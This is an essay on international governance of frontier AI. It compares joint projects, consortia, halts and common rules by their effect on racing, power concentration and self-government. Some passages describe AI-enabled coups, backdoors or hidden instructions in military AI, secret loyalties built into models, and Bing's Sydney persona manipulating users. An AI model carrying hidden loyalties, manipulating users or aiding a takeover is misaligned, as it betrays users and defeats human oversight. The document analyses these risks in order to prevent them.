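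Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose giving a single institution the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. Everyone else would have to stop immediately. Governments would order cloud companies to block training runs above a fixed size, and members would deny advanced chips to countries that didn't sign. According to *Taking control* (2023), which supports the same consortium, the worldwide limit would let the consortium's researchers work without being drawn into a race.

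The consortium would first try to match existing models with safer designs, and would make them more capable only after proving them safe. If it couldn't, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. This plan is much stricter than the other two, under which members could keep building on today's methods.

| | CERN for AI | Intelsat for AGI | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | A small US-led group, then ideally everyone | Nine founders; others may buy in | All states that sign, perhaps led by the US and China |
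| Who decides | Mostly open; wider approval for riskier steps | US majority; two-thirds for major decisions | Member states, under a treaty |
| Compute | Members contribute growing amounts | Half in the US, half in other founding countries | One site, or a network of fewer than ten laboratories |
| Security | Protection against theft by states before pooling | Encrypted model in parts; kill switches | Isolated from the internet; prison for leaks |
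| Outside developers | Members monitor them and keep a large lead | Need permission above 10²⁷ FLOP | May not train advanced models at all |
| Benefits | Wide access to weaker models | Profits by investment, with 10% for countries that keep the rules | Shared equitably among members |

Of these designs, MAGIC would most completely remove the incentive to race, if governments could set it up. But the United States and China would have to close their companies' frontier programmes before the consortium had produced anything. Hausenloy and colleagues explicitly set aside political feasibility. They argue that weaker states would join to gain a say in advanced AI and a share of its benefits, but the two leading states already have both.

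Hausenloy and colleagues also admit that one institution may make slower progress on safety than many independent groups would. They see a conflict between including every country and keeping dangerous research secret. They propose letting many countries join the ban and share the benefits, but only a few take part in the most advanced research. The other members would have to trust those few not to keep a private copy.

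### A joint project by middle powers

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but can still influence how companies use their models there. A joint project by such countries would differ from the "CERN for AI" that Brundage describes, although Miailhe calls it by the same name. Forethought calls one version an "Airbus for AGI". France, Germany, Spain and Britain built Airbus partly to avoid an American monopoly in airliners, and Airbus now has most of the market.

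Airbus succeeded by adding a competitor, which is good for airlines, but in most of the formal models another competitor would make an AI race worse. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) give a reason to expect that a new competitor could instead ease the race. If a neutral coalition had strong AI, a state that lost the race would have less to fear from the winner. That would reduce the winner's advantage, which makes a moratorium easier in the model by Roussel and colleagues. Ho and colleagues also say that such a coalition's main weakness is that it could hardly share powerful systems among its members without spreading dangerous abilities.

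Compute is the harder obstacle. By Epoch AI's figures, even a pool with all the AI compute outside the United States and China would have about a quarter as much as the United States, and foreign companies own some of those chips. Supporters can answer that the members needn't win, because a credible programme might be enough to earn them a place in an American-led project. But Forethought's list of threats such countries could make includes cutting corners on safety and selling a model to China. If the United States didn't give in and they carried out these threats, the race would become more dangerous than before.

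### Sharing only safety research

Ho and colleagues also describe an AI Safety Project, which would pool much less. It would bring leading researchers together, give them plenty of compute, and arrange access to the companies' models to study how to make AI reliable and hard to misuse. Companies would keep their capability research to themselves. This design is the easiest to start because companies could join without giving up their chance of winning the race, but they would still be racing each other. Better safety research would still reduce the risk, though in Gan's model faster racing cancels part of the improvement.

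Ho and colleagues worry that the project might take safety researchers away from the companies that most need them, and suggest letting researchers hold posts at both. Access to models is a bigger problem, because a researcher who can examine a model closely might also be able to copy it. Some work, such as testing a model for dangerous behaviour, requires only sending it questions. Studying a model's inner workings requires the model itself, but an older model may be enough, and a company risks less by sharing one. The new safety partnership between OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic shows that rivals will cooperate to some extent on safety, although three American companies face far fewer obstacles than an international project would.

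### Systems that several parties control

In their 2020 report *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Andrew Critch and David Krueger (later a co-author of "Gradual Disempowerment") treat sharing control of an AI system as a technical problem. If several parties could control one system together, each would have less reason to race to build its own. The report sets out research problems, such as how a committee whose members disagree could give a system instructions, but doesn't offer a finished technique.

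Forethought suggests using an existing technique, secret sharing, to divide control of a model among the founders. Suppose the key that unlocks the model is 7. A programmer draws the line y = 7 + 2x and gives each of three countries one point on it: (1, 9), (2, 11) and (3, 13). Any two countries can draw the line and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. A country with only one point learns nothing about the key, because lines through that point cross the axis at every possible height. With a curve that takes six points to determine, any six of nine founders could unlock the model, but no smaller group could.

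Splitting a model protects it better in storage than in use. To run it, the founders have to reassemble it in somebody's data centre, where the host might copy it. Techniques for running a model while it stays encrypted are still far too slow for frontier systems.

Kill switches have the opposite weakness, because they let one country stop everything, whereas four founders are needed to block a model if six of nine must agree to run it. A founder with a secret programme could use its kill switch to buy time for that programme, a risk that worries Brundage.

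### A broker that charges for cooperation

In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, Kapelko (2026) proposes keeping the companies separate and having a broker arrange exchanges of compute, data or research results between pairs of them. Each deal would speed up both companies and so add to the danger. The broker would therefore charge a Pigouvian tax, a fee equal to the expected extra damage, and spend the money on alignment research.

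The mechanism rests on a model in which a company launches its AI when the project becomes valuable enough. I is the cost of launching, S is the share of the value that goes to whoever comes second, π is the chance that a launch is safe, and D is the damage that an unsafe launch does to each company. Fear of coming second makes a company launch once the value reaches

I / ((1 − 2S)π)

but on average the launch only benefits the company above

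(I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

The first formula omits D because the damage hits both companies whichever of them launches. With the invented figures I = 1, S = 25%, π = 90% and D = 20, companies launch once the value reaches 2.2, but lose on average until it reaches 4.4. If alignment research raised π to 97.5%, the two thresholds would meet and this dangerous range would disappear.

Kapelko shows that no number of deals will close the gap if too much of the funded research also makes AI more capable. He adds that governments could bypass a voluntary broker, and that the fee would be as hard to calculate as the social cost of carbon.

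The fee also raises a problem he doesn't resolve. He expects the companies' gains to exceed any reasonable fee, but by his formulas a deal pays only if the two projects together are worth more than 2λe^(−λτ)D/μ, where λ is the speed of safety learning, τ is the time spent on safety research and μ is the growth rate of a project's value. With two years of safety research, a 90% chance of a safe launch and growth of 50% a year, this threshold is 0.46 × D. If D includes the harm to everyone on Earth, no two projects are worth that much, and the broker would have no deals and no money for research. A lower fee would attract deals but also subsidise the race.

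### Halting first and building together later

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think a joint project should come last. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. They mention a joint project as one way to avoid racing, but argue that the only acceptable course is to stop, because nobody yet knows how to align such a system. If all the world's developers merged and carried on, they would have no reason to hurry but still might not know how to control what they built.

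Under their agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibited training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitored those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest the same upper limit. It is low by current standards, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The agreement would also require anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s in one place to keep them in a monitored facility.

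The agreement would also restrict research. According to Scher and colleagues, better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third every year. At that rate, 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve five years from now what takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, so a limit on compute alone would gradually stop working. To enforce the research restrictions, inspectors would have to monitor researchers as well as chips, and researchers are considerably harder to monitor.

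The halt could last for decades. Governments might lift it after alignment researchers had a record of success over several years, experts agreed that the methods worked, and strong controls on misuse were in place. Another possible condition is a cautious joint AI project that the whole world can monitor.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines that last condition in more detail. A joint project could balance capability and safety research without fear of being overtaken, because everyone outside it would still be under the limit. Governments could also easily tell whether such a project existed. But its existence would be only indirect evidence that AI had become safe to develop, and the project would still have to decide when to stop and start. Few states would welcome an institution that might become more powerful than themselves. And if the agreement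 required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the limits in force for everyone by refusing.

Finke's own recommendation doesn't require a joint project. The limits would last five years, while a new organisation worked out when development would be safe. If the members couldn't agree on its conditions, they could extend the limits by two years or end them. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could leave with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. Four months' notice would offer much less protection if a member left a joint project, because a country with half of the project's chips on its soil wouldn't need to build anything.

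A halt would create two of the conditions that a pool needs. No outsider could legally develop AI faster than the pool, and negotiators would have time to settle shares while nobody was gaining a lead. Forethought has suggested a much shorter halt, in which the United States would pause for one month when AI crossed agreed thresholds and invite other countries to draft treaties. By comparison, Intelsat's founders needed about two years to reach an agreement that covered only satellites.

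The main objection to halting first is that neither Washington nor Beijing wants to. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that a halt would give up the American lead. They propose starting with transparency and smaller commitments, and expect leaders to go further once they understand the danger. If leaders do not, the later joint project cannot happen either. Brundage's gradual approach needs less agreement at the start, but its members would keep improving their models while they negotiated, and a company that pulled ahead would have less reason to join.

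## Whether one joint project would protect or weaken self-government

If one of these designs succeeded, the leading developers and their governments would run a single project that no outsider could match, and the race to build frontier AI would end. But insurers, broadcasters and ministries would still compete with their own rivals, and gradual disempowerment comes mostly from their decisions to replace people with AI. The project would help only if it changed those decisions or gave people time to prepare for them.

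### Work and income

Employers would have much the same reasons to automate if AI developers merged into one project. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, a company that employs people pays payroll taxes and has to follow rules on wages and safety, while AI carries few equivalent costs.

A slower project would give workers and schools more time to adapt, though how much this helps depends on the job. Two extra years may be enough for someone to earn back the cost of a six-month course, but not a decade of medical training. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to invest less in skills once they anticipate automation. If the project announced when it expected to automate a profession, people might stop entering that profession years before that date.

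Governments could use their shares in the project to pay citizens an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would solve one problem but worsen another, because citizens would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Owning shares might not preserve people's influence either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its head start. A project with the exclusive right to build frontier AI would face less competition than the landowners did, but companies using its AI could still become more powerful than its owners.

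The project could do most for workers by setting conditions on how its AI is used. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that firms use productivity gains to win market share instead of shortening hours, unless something makes them all act together. A country that regulates alone mainly drives production abroad, and the International Labour Organization can't punish countries that break its standards. The paper draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who found that effective governance needs monitoring that is easy to carry out and penalties that increase with the seriousness of the offence.

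A sole supplier of frontier AI could monitor how customers used its models and charge those who broke its rules more, limit their use or cut them off. For example, if it required every insurer to have a human decide appeals, no insurer would lose business to a less scrupulous rival by complying.

Terms of sale that protect workers would work only for tasks that need the project's AI. Firms could still automate a lot of work with older models they had already downloaded. Strict terms would also cost the project's owners money. Under Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" plan, for every $100 of lost profit, the United States would lose $52 and the average other founder less than $2. The smaller founders could easily afford to protect workers, but the draft treaty doesn't list terms of sale among the major decisions that need two-thirds of the vote, so the United States could reject these terms on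 its own.

### Culture

People adopt AI companions and entertainment partly because they like them. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI can offer patience and affection that many people can't easily get from others. Ending the race between developers would do little to reduce this appeal.

Society took decades to become more aware of the dangers of spam, online radicalisation and social media addiction. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to need time to develop similar cultural "antibodies" against AI propaganda and very appealing digital partners. A project that released new AI abilities slowly would give them some of that time.

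The project could also refuse to supply AI companions designed to keep lonely people talking. But whoever made that decision could decide what most of the world's AI systems say about religion, history or the project's members. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state gains unprecedented power over how its citizens understand the world when it decides which expression is acceptable. A project run by several governments could gain the same power in many countries at once.

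If there are several developers, a user who distrusts one assistant can ask another, although their models may have more in common than users realise. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile, manipulative personality that called itself Sydney. Users shared the conversations online, later models learned from them, and a few lines of instructions can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The ability to switch is still worth keeping, so a shared limit on how fast AI is developed looks safer for culture than a single supplier.

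### The state

Governments automate partly because they fear falling behind other governments. A joint project would reduce this fear if all the major military powers joined and accepted limits on how they used its AI. A project without China would do little to reduce it.

Rulers also have reasons to automate that don't depend on foreign rivals. Kulveit and colleagues observe that AI officials, if they remain under control, don't take bribes, build their own power bases or challenge orders out of conviction. This would appeal to a president who wanted obedient officials.

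The project could, for example, forbid its members to use AI against peaceful protesters. Forethought's draft already includes a promise to countries outside the project that members won't use AI to persecute people on their own soil. But the United States would have enough votes to block any enforcement against itself.

Smaller members of a joint project would run their ministries on AI they only partly controlled. At present they have no vote in the American companies that supply them, but they can change suppliers. Under a joint project they would gain a small vote but lose most of their ability to change suppliers. Whether this gives their citizens more self-government depends on how often that vote would change a decision.

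### One Western project or several

A joint project can restrain how people use AI only if customers it refuses cannot get AI elsewhere. Critics of centralisation fear this power. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025) compares a single project with several Western ones in detail. The single project it considers is mostly an American one closely tied to the US government. Forethought calls the paper a rough research note, and it contains arguments but no measurements.

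A single project would end the race between Western companies, though teams inside it might still compete. Forethought thinks the benefit could be modest, because regulation could also restrain separate companies and competition sometimes improves safety. Rivals examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to match Anthropic's promise on outside evaluators fits this pattern. But the White House Accord set no limit on the speed of AI development, so regulation now looks less likely to restrain racing than it did in 2024.

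Forethought is unsure how a joint project would affect the race with China, but its best guess is that the race would intensify. Combining Western compute could increase the American lead, and the United States could then use the extra time to pause. But China might merge its own programmes in response, try harder to steal American models, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. Bureaucracy and a lack of new ideas could also slow the American project, and leaders who had set it up to beat China would find it politically difficult to stop at the crucial moment.

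A single project would also concentrate power. There would be no rival companies with the expertise and incentive to expose its wrongdoing. Without competitors, the project would have less reason to sell its best models soon or cheaply, so everyone else would have less access to AI that could help them shape their own lives. The project would probably be closer to the government, since a president can be more deeply involved in one project than in several.

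Rationing AI through the joint project would protect workers by slowing their replacement, but it would conflict with Forethought's concern about access, because whoever had unrestricted access would get further ahead of everyone else. A rule that limited only certain uses, such as firing someone without human review, would widen that gap less than a general shortage would.

A single project could also make model theft either more or less likely. If three developers each had an independent 10% chance a year of losing a model to thieves (an invented figure), the chance that at least one would is 27%, so a single project would be safer if its own risk were below that. It could call on government security experts, but it would be a more valuable target and might face earlier and more serious attacks. Forethought thinks a single project is more likely to keep models from ordinary criminals than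 from China, which has the means to steal them and would have an even stronger motive.

Forethought tentatively guesses that centralising would be bad overall, because the concentration of power would outweigh fairly small benefits. It is more confident that the question is open: "If you are very confident that centralizing would be good — you shouldn't be." It would reconsider if only a single project could achieve good enough security, if regulation failed to restrain Western companies, or if China didn't speed up in response. Good safeguards against abuse of power would also change its view, but it has seen none that are nearly strong enough.

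The guess also depends on how likely misaligned AI is to cause a catastrophe, which Forethought's researchers put below 10%. Someone who thought the risk was several times higher would have more reason to accept concentrated power if it slowed the race.

### Coups with few conspirators

The worst outcome of concentrated power would be a coup in which AI replaced the people who might refuse to take part. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers use their unrestricted access to the company's next AI system to consolidate power.

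Automated armed forces would make it easier for a small group to seize power. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which cites work by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar on this risk, someone could take control of military AI through a backdoor or through instructions hidden by insiders.

Forethought argues that a single project increases the danger. Its leaders could keep the most advanced systems for themselves, because no competitor would force them to release anything. They could also more easily build secret loyalties into those systems, since few outsiders would have the skill to find them. And the project's close ties to the government would leave fewer independent centres of power to resist.

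However, the scenario in *AI Behind Closed Doors* takes place inside a private company, so having several developers doesn't remove the danger. One of them might pull far ahead once AI could do AI research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a temporary leader could then make its lead permanent, for instance by filing vast numbers of patents or influencing regulation in its own favour.

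Governments could try to prevent this without a merger. Forethought suggests outside oversight, cheap access to models close to the frontier, and requiring the leading developer to sell competitors any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. A joint project with safeguards should therefore be compared with separate developers with safeguards. Nobody has tested either set of safeguards on AI that could help stage a coup.

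### Can member governments check one another?

An international project might avoid some of the dangers of an American one. In its later plan, Forethought argues that each member would fear the others and insist on checks and balances. It also thinks that few leaders of democracies want to rule as dictators, so a group of them is less likely than a single leader to support a takeover.

Suppose each of nine leaders independently has a 10% chance of supporting a takeover. If a decision needs the approval of any six, the chance of finding enough supporters is about 1 in 16,000, compared with 1 in 10 if one country can decide alone. Forethought's plan would require six founders to approve major decisions but let the United States make ordinary ones alone. Real leaders also influence one another, and the same crisis could persuade several of them at once.

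One major decision would be what the AI's own rules may contain. Forethought wants them to prevent loyalty to any single country or person. Such rules would make a takeover harder if inspectors could tell whether the AI followed them. Dividing control of the model among the founders would add another obstacle, at least while the model was in storage.

Even if the checks worked perfectly, they would mainly protect governments from each other. Nine governments could respect every vote and still replace their own civil servants and soldiers with AI. Citizens would also need courts, parliaments or independent auditors with power over how their own government uses the system.

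In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) draws on interviews with experts to recommend internal checks for a project run by the US government. A civilian board of technical specialists would make legally binding decisions. Congress would give it the power to approve or reject the training of larger models and the use of new models inside the project. At each major stage, developers would have to argue that continuing was safe, and they could proceed only if a supermajority of the board approved.

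Stopping would be much easier than continuing. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, though a longer pause would need more senior approval. The president could also order a halt, but only the board could decide to resume. Separate teams would audit the project and estimate its risks, and staff could raise objections anonymously through a representative. A single project could apply one set of pause thresholds without the risk that a less careful American company would overtake it.

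These rules are better suited to preventing accidents than abuses of power. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests choosing the board much as an existing nuclear safety board is chosen. The president nominates that board's five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. If the AI project's board also had five members and needed four votes to approve a new model, the president's party couldn't do so alone. But if the president ignored the board, somebody would still have to enforce its decision.

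Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the project to prepare for an internal coup, and says that stopping one might require an emergency shutdown or military intervention. Military intervention fails if the plotters control the AI that runs the military. She doesn't claim to have solved this problem, and she leaves the wider risk of concentrated power out of her proposal. A joint project could strengthen her design by letting different governments appoint the board, the auditors and the people who control the data centres.

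### Stopping one project and surviving its failure

A single project is easier to stop than ten separate ones, because fewer people have to agree. It could also stop training new models while its existing ones kept running, so a pause wouldn't cut off hospitals or payment systems. This is an advantage over rival programmes if researchers find a danger in a model before they release it.

If a model that the whole world already uses has a fault, every customer has to choose between a faulty service and none. Keeping an older model in reserve would help only if it didn't have the same fault. Forethought suggests limiting a central project to training and testing basic models, which several companies could adapt and sell. This would give customers a choice of supplier and weaken the project's control over them. But the adapted models would probably still share weaknesses, as models from the same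 company tend to. Having separate teams build two models, as CERN does with its detectors, would reduce this danger but cost more and slow the work.

### Rivals, a common rule or a joint project

A common rule on development would leave the companies separate. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) supports a similar combination, in which competition limits companies' power while central bodies, some of which can demand evidence, prevent dangerous concentrations of power. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) warns that powerful people or AI systems could capture such central infrastructure and disable it or turn it into a weapon. A captured regulator could do enormous damage, but unlike a captured joint project, it wouldn't necessarily have a frontier model.

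A common rule can also start with a few willing participants. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) argues that even partial coordination is useful because it makes participants less uncertain about how the others will respond in a crisis. The participants would still face competition from everyone who hadn't joined.

The table marks whether each judgement rests on evidence or argument. Results from formal models count as argument.

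| | Rival programmes | Common rule over separate developers | One joint project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | Strong pressure, though some companies paused in 2026 (evidence) | Weaker if developers detect cheating quickly (argument) | Weak among members (argument); an outsider can restart the race (evidence from the Human Genome Project) |
| Concentration of power | A few companies own most AI compute (evidence); one could pull far ahead (argument) | Similar, plus a regulator that someone could capture (argument) | Greatest, unless votes and split control work (argument) |
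| Pressure to adopt AI | Strong (argument); fewer young people get hired in exposed jobs, for disputed reasons (evidence) | Unchanged unless the rule also covers use (argument) | Unchanged unless the project sets conditions for all customers (argument) |
| Fragility | Different models often make the same mistakes (evidence); customers can switch (argument) | Much the same as with rivals (argument) | Easier to secure and stop, but one fault could reach every customer (argument) |

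Most of the evidence concerns rival programmes because nobody has tried the alternatives with frontier AI. Judging by the arguments alone, a joint project has the best chance of ending a race among its members, but a common rule would concentrate less power. The choice depends mainly on whether inspectors could enforce the rule. If they couldn't, a joint project might be the only way to slow development, and its members would have to accept more concentrated power.

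A joint project could also enforce conditions on the use of AI more easily, but its owners would profit from weakening those conditions. A regulator that sold no AI would have less of a conflict of interest, though it would need the cooperation of many countries.
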